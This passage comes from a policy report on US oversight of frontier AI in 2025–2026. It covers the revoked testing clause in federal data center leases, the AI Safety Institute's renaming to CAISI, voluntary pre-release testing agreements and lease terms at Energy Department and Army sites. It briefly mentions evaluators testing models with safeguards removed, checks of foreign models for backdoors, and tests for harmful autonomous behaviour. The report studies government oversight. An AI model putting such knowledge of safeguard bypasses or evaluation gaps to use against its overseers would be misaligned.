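| Investor limits | Operators report sources of capital and exclude investors whom the departments consider a risk | None |
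| Model evaluation | Operators sign a memorandum on evaluation with Commerce and cooperate with recurring assessments | None |

Trump kept the offer of federal land and dropped nearly all the conditions. He also extended the program to developers on private land, who can qualify for faster permits and financial support. His order takes up four pages of the Federal Register, compared with 21 for Biden's.

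The July order does not forbid a testing condition, and the Departments of Energy and Defense can still negotiate lease terms under the laws that let them lease land. Section 9 also requires Energy and Interior to consult the Commerce Department about which companies should receive sites. The government's model testers work at Commerce, so a Commerce Secretary who cared about testing could have recommended companies that agreed to it. This arrangement would have been much weaker than Biden's, because the secretary could have ignored testing and a company's promise might not have appeared in its lease.

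In January, Trump had ordered a review of what agencies had done under the 2023 AI order, but he did not order one for the infrastructure order. There was much less to undo, because agencies had spent 15 months acting on the 2023 order before he took office, and the infrastructure order had been in force for only six days by then.

### The stated reason

The July order gives no reason for the revocation, though its opening section refers generally to "easing Federal regulatory burdens". The White House was more specific in a fact sheet published the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, saying that Biden's order would have burdened data centers on federal land with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements".

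The climate part of this claim is fair. Biden wrote clean energy into both the site searches and the lease terms.

The DEI part is much harder to find in the text. None of the 16 selection criteria or ten lease terms in the Federal Register sets a diversity requirement. The closest provisions concern labor standards, benefits for nearby communities, consultation with Tribal nations and help for small companies. None of these calls for recruiting or favoring people by race or sex, though a critic might call some of them social policy.

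The main official documents on the land program between January and July were the Department of Energy's April request and the accompanying press release, Trump's July order, and the White House fact sheet. None of them mentions model testing, so the administration appears never to have publicly explained why it dropped the testing clause.

### Rejected, or lost with the rest of the order

The administration may have removed the testing clause because it opposed the clause itself, or because Biden had bundled it with climate and labor terms that Trump disliked.

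There is good evidence that the terms were revoked as a bundle rather than judged one by one. Trump had said in January that he liked the land program, and the White House objected in July only to the DEI and climate terms. He could have amended the order to remove those terms, but revoking it took a single sentence. The new order also lacks several terms that he had no obvious political reason to oppose. For example, Biden had required operators to exclude investors who posed a national-security risk and to buy American-made chips or plan for their use. These aims fit Trump's own emphasis on competition with China and on domestic manufacturing. If his staff had removed only the lease terms they disliked, they would probably have kept some of these among the ten.

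Bundling explains how the clause lost its legal force, but not why Trump left it out of the replacement. His staff were writing a new order on the same subject and could have restored the clause in one sentence. In April, the Department of Energy had already separated Biden's terms, reusing his rule on costs and turning his clean-power requirement into questions. Trump had also ended the duty to report safety-test results when he revoked the 2023 order on his first day. An administration that wanted fewer obligations on AI developers had some reason to leave out this one too, though nobody gave that as the reason.

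The word "rejected" could also describe two different positions. An official might oppose all government testing of AI models, or might welcome testing but think that a company should not have to accept it in return for land. Later events fit the second position better. The government continued voluntary testing of models after Commerce renamed AISI, and in June 2026 Trump set up a voluntary framework for government access to the most capable models. But that framework came almost a year after the July order, and views in the White House could have changed in between.

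Most likely, Trump revoked the order because of its climate terms and nobody with enough influence cared to save the testing clause. If so, the administration need not have been hostile to testing, but it saw little value in making testing a condition of using federal land.

Internal documents could settle whether officials rejected the testing conditions. The most useful would be drafts of the July order and comments on it from the Commerce Department and the White House budget office. If an official deleted a testing clause from an early draft, that would be strong evidence of rejection. If no draft or comment included such a clause, bundling and neglect would be the better explanation. Commerce's records could also show whether AISI prepared a memorandum for tenants to sign, and whether anyone told it to stop.

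The companies' replies to the April request might also help, if some objected to outside evaluation. The Department of Energy said it would not publish a collection of the replies, and it let companies mark parts of them as confidential. The leases the departments sign later are a more accessible test. If officials add detailed security terms to leases that have no clean-power requirement, and still leave out model evaluation, they could not attribute the omission to Biden's climate policy.

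### How long such measures last

The 2023 AI order lasted 448 days and the infrastructure order 190, but these totals are misleading because Biden was in office for most of the first period and almost none of the second. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office and the infrastructure order six months later.

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower studied executive orders issued since the 1930s to find out why some last longer than others. She found that presidents are more likely to revoke an order when their politics are far from those of the president who signed it, so both of Biden's orders were at risk from the start. Political distance alone cannot explain why one lasted longer than the other, since the same president signed both and the same president revoked both. The difference is probably due to their subjects. Trump wanted data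 centers on federal land, whereas his party had campaigned against the 2023 order. His support for the land program delayed the revocation of the testing clause, but he could keep the program without the clause.

The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in Biden's last days in office, to control exports of advanced AI chips. The rule tied some foreign buyers' access to chips to security conditions. PYMNTS's *This Week in AI* noted in late January that Trump had left Biden's chip export policy unchanged, along with the order on federal land. The department dropped the rule in May, two days before companies had to begin complying with most of it and two months before the infrastructure order was revoked, and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. A regulation is normally harder to remove than an executive order, but that gave the rule little protection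 in practice because the department responsible for enforcing it could decline to do so.

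## June 2025 to May 2026: the AI Safety Institute is renamed and keeps testing

The Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but kept the office that tests AI models. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the office from the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and rewrote its mission. By May 2026, CAISI had testing agreements with five AI developers, up from two when Biden left office. None of the five is known to have received federal land or computing time in return for signing.

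### A new name and a new mission

Lutnick presented the change as a break with Biden. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But AISI had no binding rules for him to lift, because it had no power to regulate companies and its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary.

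The table compares Lutnick's statement with AISI's founding vision of May 2024, which NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* summarizes. Raimondo was Biden's Commerce Secretary.

| Subject | AISI, May 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Make AI beneficial by making it safe, on the principle that safety depends on science | Evaluate and "enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure to national security standards |
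| Measurement | Advance the science of AI safety, including better metrics and testing methods | Write guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems |
| Industry practice | Develop, demonstrate and spread safety practices | Help industry develop voluntary standards |
| Model testing | Improve underdeveloped testing and validation methods | Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national-security risks |
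| Foreign models | No separate goal | Assess adversaries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other agencies | Support institutions and coordination around AI safety | Develop and run evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies |
| Other countries | Build a global network of AI safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and secure US dominance of AI standards |

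The largest reversal is in the last row. Raimondo wanted foreign governments as partners in safety research, while Lutnick wanted CAISI to protect American companies from foreign rules.

Testing changed less. Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In his October 2024 memorandum, Biden had also asked AISI to test whether models could behave autonomously in harmful ways or automate the building of other dangerous models. Lutnick's "such as" leaves CAISI free to study those two additional risks, but a manager short of staff could reasonably treat them as optional.

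The office stayed within NIST and still relied on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. It continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. ARI, an advocacy group, called this "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the day after the announcement, saw a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". He also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because CAISI was to uphold national security standards that would not limit the companies. The two readings are compatible, since Lutnick kept most of the tests but changed the reason for doing them.

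Some Republicans also saw continuity. Representative Jay Obernolte of California, who was preparing a bill to write CAISI into law, said the old and new offices had "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk. At the same 2026 hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported the idea of a permanent office but wanted its main focus to be standards, which he considered NIST's strength, rather than testing.

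CAISI published a comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI with leading American models. In March 2026 it began work with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). It also partnered with the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, on evaluation methods, and started a program on standards for AI agents.

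### CAISI in the AI Action Plan

In July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gave CAISI a much longer list of tasks. More than a dozen of its recommendations name the office. The most important is that CAISI should lead evaluations of frontier systems for national-security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons would help.

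The plan justifies this testing partly by competition with other countries. It argues that because American developers are ahead, the risks in their models are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. An administration that dislikes regulating AI companies can accept this argument because it makes testing American models a way to learn about foreign threats.

CAISI was also to examine foreign AI systems for backdoors, study Chinese models for censorship and help other agencies run their own evaluations. It would hold at least two meetings a year for agencies and researchers to share evaluation methods. Under the plan, agencies were to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers, including at CAISI.

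These recommendations created no duties for companies. Bullock (2025) listed the section on national-security evaluations first in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, but said the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and agency action. The law firm Steptoe noted that CAISI cannot issue regulations. It thought the evaluations were unlikely to bring new legal requirements at first, although their findings might eventually prompt some.

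The plan does not make access to federal land or compute depend on model testing. It directs agencies with large landholdings to identify sites for data centers and the power plants that would serve them. The safeguards are security conditions, intended mainly to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of the infrastructure. The infrastructure chapter mentions CAISI several times, mostly in relation to cybersecurity and the response to AI incidents. CAISI's only data center task in that chapter is to help write security standards for facilities used by the military and intelligence agencies. The plan also recommends giving startups and academics better access to computing power, without requiring them to submit their models for evaluation.

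Trump's advisers were willing to attach conditions to other federal benefits. They wanted every institution that receives federal research money to order synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and they asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". They also wanted agencies to buy large language models only from developers that keep the models free of "top-down ideological bias". The White House could have proposed a similar condition for data center sites, but it left frontier model testing to partnership with the developers.

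### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official description. The agreements let government evaluators test the companies' models before public release, assess them again afterward and carry out related research.

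Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. If an ordinary version refuses an evaluator's request for help with a pathogen, the evaluator learns that the safeguards worked once but not how much the model knows. Testing a version without safeguards shows what someone could get from the model by stealing it or bypassing its safeguards.

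The agreements also support testing in classified environments. This matters for subjects such as nuclear weapons, where the test questions and correct answers may be secret. Lutnick's 2025 mission statement had not assigned this kind of testing to CAISI, giving it the lead only on unclassified evaluations.

Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. Its members are experts in AI and national security from several agencies, and they regularly give feedback on the evaluations. The taskforce lets a small office draw on knowledge it could not afford to hire, and it gives other agencies a reason to want CAISI to continue.

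NIST says little about what companies must do. It says developers "frequently" supply models without safeguards, but not whether the agreements require this. Any changes companies make to their products after a test are voluntary. NIST mentions no power to delay a release and no penalty for a company that stops cooperating.

However, the voluntary agreements could cover models that Biden's testing clause would have missed. NIST does not describe the agreements as limited to models linked to a federal site, so CAISI can test a frontier model that Google trained entirely in its own data centers, if Google agrees.

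NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. If all of them came after the August 2024 agreements, that would be about two a month. NIST did not break down the total by year, company, or whether the test came before or after release. Some of the evaluations may date from Biden's presidency, so it is unclear from the total whether testing sped up or slowed down under Trump. The new agreements are better evidence that testing continued.

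### What is known of the renegotiated terms

NIST also said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk identifies those partnerships as the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The plan came out in July 2025, so CAISI must have finished renegotiating between then and May 2026.

No text of the original or revised agreements is known to be public, so any account of the changes relies largely on inference. The two documents that guided the changes suggest more attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to the state of international competition. In 2024, NIST said that AISI would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. NIST's 2026 announcement still refers to product improvements but does not mention the British institute. That might reflect a change in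 the agreements or only in what NIST chose to publicize.

Several practical terms are also unknown, including how long before release CAISI receives a model, who decides whether to publish the results, and how much notice a company must give before it withdraws. A company could claim to support pre-deployment evaluation whether it hands over a model two days or two months before release, but CAISI could do far more testing in two months.

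Still, the renegotiation shows that Anthropic and OpenAI were willing to continue. Both had signed with Biden's officials and could have let the arrangement lapse when the administration changed. Anthropic stayed even though it was in a serious dispute with the Pentagon by spring 2026.

### The White House intervenes twice

AISI's first director was Elizabeth Kelly, whom CSIS interviewed during her first year in the post for *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). In 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. He was out of the post within days, in April, shortly before CAISI announced the new agreements.

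Accounts of his departure differ. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department selected someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. A Commerce official thanked him and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. But the Washington Post, as cited by MeriTalk, reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, citing The Hill, puts this four days after he started.

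The dispute with Anthropic makes the second version plausible. The company had refused the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security". An official could also have had the less political concern that Burns would oversee tests of models from two former employers. But the same concern would apply to many of the people the Action Plan wanted CAISI to recruit, because leading AI researchers often come from the companies that build frontier models.

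Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced Burns. The department had named him by April 23, and CAISI announced the three agreements 12 days later. Staff had probably done most of the negotiating before he arrived, which would explain why the upheaval did not stop them. Fall resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

The second intervention concerned the agreements. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the web page describing them had disappeared by the afternoon of May 11, six days after the announcement. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's general website. NIST had also sent out the text in an e-mail bulletin, so a record of it remained.

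*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI. The officials may simply have wanted the Commerce Department to wait for the president's policy. The article does not suggest that any company withdrew. It reports that CAISI was still evaluating models in June, although officials had by then told it to stop publishing its assessments.

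Removing the announcement still took away the main official account of what the companies had accepted, because the agreements were unpublished. The two episodes also show how little independence CAISI had. Without changing any law or regulation, the White House could apparently force out CAISI's director within a week and decide what CAISI told the public about its own agreements.

### Why testing continued without a link to compute

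Lutnick replaced AISI's mission through a press statement, and CAISI revised the 2024 agreements with the companies' consent. These changes are unsurprising, since policy statements and voluntary agreements are the two easiest kinds of document to change. But the officials who rewrote them kept the government's access to models before release.

Testing continued, and the number of participating developers grew from two to five. No known term made any company's access to land or computing time depend on taking part. Neither NIST nor MeriTalk named Meta, which also develops large AI models, as a participant, and CAISI had no evident way to make it sign an agreement. A developer that refused would have missed the government's findings about its models and perhaps lost some goodwill, but it could have kept building data centers.

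The best-supported explanation for why testing survived is its national-security purpose. Lutnick and the Action Plan both justified testing by citing weapons, cyberattacks and foreign adversaries. These concerns fitted Trump's priorities, unlike the clean-power terms that surrounded Biden's testing clause. Officials could keep the tests and still say they had rejected the previous administration's approach to safety.

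CAISI's budget was so small that closing the office would have saved very little, which probably helped it survive the change of administration. The small budget also limits its work, and it may be unable to test every important model thoroughly. Experts told the Wall Street Journal that CAISI was underfinanced compared with similar groups abroad.

Developers also had reasons to support CAISI. Lutnick's statement and the May 2026 announcement describe it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. Without it, a company might have to arrange separate tests with intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security, each with its own methods and demands. OpenAI has told administration officials that CAISI is important and that they should preserve its power, according to the Hindustan Times.

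That lobbying became public only in June 2026, a year after Lutnick decided to keep the office, so it cannot prove that companies influenced his decision. When Lutnick announced the new name, ARI cited support from industry groups, lawmakers and the public. But ARI wanted the work to continue, so it had an interest in describing that support as broad.

The companies' support may also have depended on testing being voluntary. They could learn from CAISI's findings and keep control of their release dates. If they could have lost a data center site by refusing, they would have had more reason to resist the tests, or at least to bargain hard over the terms.

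## July 2025 to December 2026: data center leases on federal land

While CAISI negotiated voluntary testing agreements, the Department of Energy looked for companies to build data centers on its land. By December 2026 it had chosen developers for two of its four sites, but no signed data center lease at any of the four is publicly known. Its published terms include strict rules on foreign ownership, but no term is known to require a company to let the government evaluate its models.

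### Four sites and two selected developers

On July 24, 2025, the U.S. Department of Energy chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River as sites for AI data centers and energy infrastructure, citing Trump's new permitting order. According to *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, the department could have partners by the end of the year.

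The department started with Idaho on September 8. It offered about 44,000 acres, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* (2025) explains that developers would have to find their own electricity, buy water rights on the open market and arrange their own fiber connections. The department expected to choose several projects by mid-December 2025, but it does not appear to have announced any.

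At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the department offered two areas totaling about 245 acres. One is next to the national laboratory, and the other includes the site of a wartime uranium enrichment plant that is now part of a national historical park. *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced Reactors* (Akers, 2025) gives a proposal deadline of December 1, 2025, and says the department planned to notify the winners in the first half of 2026. The department instead turned the proposals down. A spokesman said it would concentrate on completing and signing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, a former enrichment site in Ohio, according to Hellbender Press' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge — for now* (2026). He gave no other reason and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

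The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons, ran the competition for Savannah River in South Carolina. On July 20, 2026, it chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt data center. The project would generate about 2 gigawatts of its own power, first from natural gas and later from nuclear. NNSA (2026) said that the selection was not a final lease award, and that any agreement would still need safety and security evaluations, permits and other federal approvals.

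The Paducah project in Kentucky is larger. On July 29, 2026, the department announced that the investment firm Brookfield would develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt data center campus there. The power company NextEra Energy would build and own the energy infrastructure, including 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and gives 2031 as the expected completion date for construction.

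Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, reported that the companies and the department had signed a partnership. This was evidently not the lease, because the department's spokesman still described the Paducah lease as unfinished a month later. The department has signed a lease for about 100 acres at Paducah with another company, General Matter (U.S. Department of Energy, *CX-271063*, 2026), but that lease is separate from the data center project.

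| Site | Land offered | Selected developer | Data center lease by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | About 44,000 acres | None announced | None known |
| Oak Ridge | About 245 acres | None; proposals turned down | None |
| Paducah | Up to 700 acres | Brookfield for the data center, NextEra for power | Unsigned in late August 2026; no later signing known |
| Savannah River | 3,103 acres in ten tracts | Amentum | Under negotiation since July 2026; no signing known |

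A Paducah campus finished in 2031 would be more than three years behind the end-of-2027 target in both Biden's order and the April 2025 request for information. An internal review may have added to the delay. According to a procurement website's undated summary of the U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposals* for Oak Ridge, the department had temporarily paused all its requests for AI and energy projects on its land.

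### The terms offered at Oak Ridge

The Oak Ridge competition produced no tenant, but its request for proposals shows what the department wanted from one. The four sites' requests are probably similar, since Perkins Coie found that all four focused on the same three kinds of project.

Ownership gets the most attention. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) limited bidding to companies organized under US law with majority domestic ownership and control. Bidders had to disclose the foreign connections of every proposed participant and certify that none was an "entity of concern". Congress defined that category in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, using several existing government lists of foreign companies that it considered a risk.

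The department would have kept reviewing the project for foreign influence throughout the lease, and the tenant would have had 15 business days to report a change in foreign ownership or control. If the department found a risk, it could have told the tenant to remove a person or company from the project. If the risk was serious and the tenant could not reduce it enough, the department could have ended the lease. The tenant would have had no right of appeal.

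A tenant would also have needed the department's written approval to sublet the land, transfer the lease, pledge it to a lender or change the ownership of the project. Development would have had to meet the department's security requirements, and the tenant could not have harmed the security of the neighboring federal site. MeriTalk's account of a department request with closely matching wording lists cybersecurity compliance among the bidders' duties.

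The objectives and general lease requirements in the Oak Ridge request include no duty to submit models for evaluation, do not mention AISI or CAISI, and set no standard for protecting model weights. The department describes the requirements as incomplete, and the draft lease and possible mandatory clauses it attached could have added others. A procurement website's summary of the draft lease, posted with the U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), covers construction, insurance, security, transfers and termination, but does not mention model testing.

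The government would have had a right to enter the property at reasonable times. An inspector could have used this right to look at the building and its equipment, but a CAISI evaluator would have needed a separate term giving access to the model to query one running on the servers.

The U.S. Department of Energy hoped a project might help meet the national laboratory's computing needs from as early as October 2028, but it did not require the tenant to reserve any capacity for government use or promise to buy any. Its press release, *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, advertised the offer as "more than a ground lease" because companies might form a partnership with the national laboratories. Such a partnership could have included model testing if both sides had wanted it.

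Bidders had little reason to volunteer for safety testing. The department gave the most weight to the government's financial return and the bidder's finances, and the least to the bidder's descriptions of the project and the plan for carrying it out. Biden's selection criteria did not reward testing either, but his lease terms required it.

### The Army's leases

In March 2026 the Army also conditionally selected developers for data centers at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. No signed lease or published lease text is known for either base, so the terms on security and testing are unclear.

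The Army has since put more emphasis on power plants. In September 2026 it made conditional awards for power generation at six eastern bases, under a request that did not include data centers. On November 19 it asked for proposals at nine more bases, from Fort Bragg in North Carolina to Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State. The Army prefers proposals for a power plant with a data center and will accept a power plant alone, but it will not consider a data center alone. Proposals are due on January 18, 2027.

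The new leases would run for an initial 25 years, compared with up to 50 under the earlier power request. The developer would have to supply the base with backup power within an hour of a grid failure and keep supplying it for at least 14 days. The Army prefers bidders that can supply it for up to 90 days, and it will reject without evaluation any proposal that does not meet the minimum. Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026) adds that developers must test the backup arrangements at the start and then at least once a year.

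That backup duty is much more precise than the testing clause in Biden's order. It specifies what the developer must do, how quickly and for how long, and it requires regular tests. A company that will not agree to it is excluded from the competition. A model-testing term could be equally specific, for example by giving evaluators access 60 days before a model's release and requiring a new evaluation after each major update.

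The Army's first choice for the data centers is a hardened, physically isolated campus that can handle top-secret work. Its second choice is a very large facility for AI and other intensive computing. Neither preference gives the Army a right to evaluate a tenant's models or a guaranteed share of the computing. The developer must find its own customers, and the Army does not commit to buying power or data center capacity (National Law Review, 2026).

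The ownership rules resemble those at Oak Ridge. Bidders must be organized in the United States and majority US-owned, and the Army will review every proposal for undue foreign influence. The lease will also include several cybersecurity requirements, among them the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a Defense Department program for checking how well contractors protect sensitive information. These ownership and cybersecurity conditions address security and do not require safety testing.

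### Conditions compared by site

In the table, "not mentioned" means that official announcements and published accounts of the request mention no such term. The full request or the eventual lease could still contain one.

| Site | Evaluation of models by AISI, CAISI or others | Protection of model weights | Cybersecurity | Foreign ownership | Government access to computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
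| Idaho | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Request aimed at US companies | No duty mentioned; tenants may pay part of the rent in kind |
| Oak Ridge | None in the general lease requirements | None in the general lease requirements | Compliance expected; standard unclear | Majority US ownership; monitoring throughout the lease | An aim, but no duty |
| Paducah | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Request aimed at American companies | Not mentioned |
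| Savannah River | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Reviews of network connections | Majority US ownership; foreign-influence review | Mainly commercial use; no duty mentioned |
| Fort Bliss and Dugway | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nine Army bases | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Several military and federal requirements | Majority US ownership; foreign-influence review | Preference for facilities that can handle classified work; no duty |

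The evidence is uneven. The Oak Ridge entries rest mainly on the request, and the entries for the nine bases rest on two detailed legal summaries. The Savannah River entries come from a procurement website's summary of the documents in NNSA's *Request for Proposals*. The Idaho entries draw on the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) and accounts by law firms, including Holland & Knight (2025) on the rent. Paducah has the thinnest record, mainly press releases and a short West Kentucky Star report, *Department of Energy seeks offers to build AI data*. The department may also be closest to signing the Paducah lease, so the text of that lease would be the most useful addition to the table.

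### Which of Biden's conditions came back

Limits on foreign investors returned most clearly. Trump's July 2025 permitting order omitted them, but within ten weeks the Department of Energy had included them in the Oak Ridge request. These limits were stricter than Biden's clause (vi) in one respect, because they excluded any bidder without majority domestic ownership.

The departments also continued to require new power plants, but no longer required them to be clean. At Oak Ridge, bidders had to include new generation or plan to work with someone building it nearby, and NNSA would not consider a Savannah River proposal without power generation. Both selected projects will rely on natural gas, at least at first. The Department of Energy and NNSA also cite the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a commitment that data centers will not raise consumers' electricity rates.

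Security and supply-chain conditions returned in part. The Army requires bidders to show where their equipment comes from and to exclude prohibited foreign entities, but no published term is known to match Biden's standards for protecting model weights or his requirement on American-made chips. Labor standards are mostly missing too. The Davis-Bacon Act, which sets minimum wages for federal construction work, does not apply to the Army's projects while the Army is only the landlord and provides no public funding. It does apply to work a developer does for the Army as part of the rent.

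The published terms include neither the testing clause nor the recurring assessments that Biden required in clause (vii). The White House said it revoked Biden's order because of its climate and diversity terms, but that does not explain why the new requests omit testing. Officials wrote the requests from scratch, without a clean-power rule, and added detailed terms on ownership, so they could have added one on testing too. Its absence at Oak Ridge therefore looks more like a choice, or at least a low priority, than a side effect of Biden having put testing in the same order as the climate and diversity terms.

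A more ordinary explanation is that officials used the tools they already had. The Department of Energy had an established procedure for foreign-influence reviews, with a disclosure form, a contact office and definitions written by Congress. Some of the Army's limits on batteries also come from annual defense acts. But for model testing, the staff writing a land lease would have needed to work out an arrangement with the Commerce Department, and no law or presidential order required them to.

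### Would developers have accepted a testing condition?

In 2025 the government was in a weak position to impose conditions. Developers seemed wary of federal leasing restrictions, environmental reviews and base security when they could find comparable private sites, according to the National Law Review, and the military's requests for data centers that year had mixed results. A safety testing requirement would have given developers another reason to choose private sites.

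Power supply is also a problem at federal sites. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, studied 12 military sites and 17 Department of Energy sites for *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* (2026), and modeled the cost of powering a 1-gigawatt data center at 31 locations, including some from private industry. Almost none of the federal sites had enough generation nearby for a data center of that size, and the energy infrastructure would cost about as much as the data center itself.

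A company that leases a federal site but has to pay for its own power plant is mainly getting cheap land from the government. It can reasonably ask why that should give evaluators access to its most valuable product.

By late 2026, however, federal land had become more attractive to developers because many communities were resisting data centers, and building on federal land can exempt a developer from some local restrictions. According to the Oak Ridge request, for example, local zoning rules do not apply to federal property inside the city. Hellbender Press reported that the two counties around Oak Ridge were introducing two-year moratoriums on data centers, although these did not cover the city itself.

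The exemption helps less if opponents can still delay a project. In a RAND workshop, 14 participants from government and industry worked through a scenario in which local opposition, lawsuits and disputes over infrastructure at a federal site grew into a security crisis. The Army seems to share that concern, because it requires data center bidders to assess local opposition and explain how they would respond.

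The Army nevertheless demanded more from developers in November than it had in June. It halved the maximum initial lease term, cut the time allowed for starting backup power from four hours to one, and refused to negotiate the main lease terms. Officials evidently thought some developers would still bid. It will be clearer after the January deadline whether they were right, but even a strong response would be only indirect evidence of how companies would react to model testing requirements. A company can include the cost of backup power in its price, whereas a bad test result could delay a product or damage the company's reputation.

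### Reaching the tenant that trains the model

The companies that sign these leases may never train an AI model. Brookfield finances and operates infrastructure, NextEra sells power and Amentum does engineering work for the government. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are on the attendance list for the Savannah River information day, according to the summary of NNSA's documents, but NNSA chose a different developer. They or other AI companies might rent space or computing power in the finished building.

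Biden's testing clause dealt with part of this problem by applying to companies that owned or operated a frontier data center. If clause (v) had been in force for Paducah, Brookfield would have had to sign a memorandum with the Commerce Department because it will operate the campus. NextEra would not have had to, because it will own only the energy infrastructure. This division is sensible, since a power company has nothing for a model evaluator to test. The clause would not have applied to the Army's September awards for power plants.

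The memorandum's weak point is that an AI developer can rent computing power without signing it. If a developer rented half the Paducah campus and trained a frontier model there, only Brookfield would have signed the memorandum.

The department could solve this by requiring the operator to include a testing duty in its contracts with customers. The department would be wise to limit the duty to customers that train frontier models. A large campus may also serve banks, hospitals and small software companies, and CAISI could not test all their systems and would have no reason to. The operator might not know what each customer trains, so the contract would also need to require customers to declare large training runs.

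Current leases contain rules that apply to companies other than the one that signs. At Oak Ridge, only foreign future tenants would have faced restrictions, according to the summary of the U.S. Department of Energy's answers to bidders. The Army's battery rules may apply to suppliers at every level. The Department of Energy could similarly use its right to approve subleases to accept only new tenants that agree to testing. However, a customer that buys computing time as a service may not need a sublease, so this method could miss the companies that matter most.

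The lease would also have to say what happens when a customer refuses. If Brookfield could lose the whole site because one customer refused, its lenders would probably object, since more than $100 billion is at stake. A more workable penalty would be to suspend that customer's use of the data center until it cooperated. The operator would lose some revenue, but the other customers and the power plant could keep operating.

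A testing duty would matter most for developers that have not already agreed to testing. CAISI has voluntary agreements with Google and Microsoft, so it could probably evaluate a model that either company trained at Paducah. Meta has no known agreement. If it rented the same space, the department could not use the lease to obtain access for CAISI unless the lease included a testing duty.

The department needs to settle this early, because it may sign the Paducah lease years before anyone knows who will train models there. RAND recommends that the government write formal guidelines for public-private data center projects, covering engagement at each site, the division of risk, security responsibilities and the cost of closing a site down. The list does not include model evaluation, but a duty for operators to pass testing terms on to their customers could fit under security responsibilities.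 Standard wording would save each site office from writing its own. The government can withdraw guidelines as easily as any other policy statement, though, so the wording would be better protected in a signed lease.

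## October 2025 to December 2026: Department of Energy computing partnerships

The Department of Energy also shares its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories with AI companies. It has more control over these arrangements than over a lease, because a national laboratory runs each supercomputer and decides who may use it. By December 2026 the department had opened one new shared supercomputer and signed memoranda of understanding with 24 organizations, including most of the leading American AI developers. No known published term requires any of them to let the government evaluate their models.

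### The Genesis Mission's rules for partners

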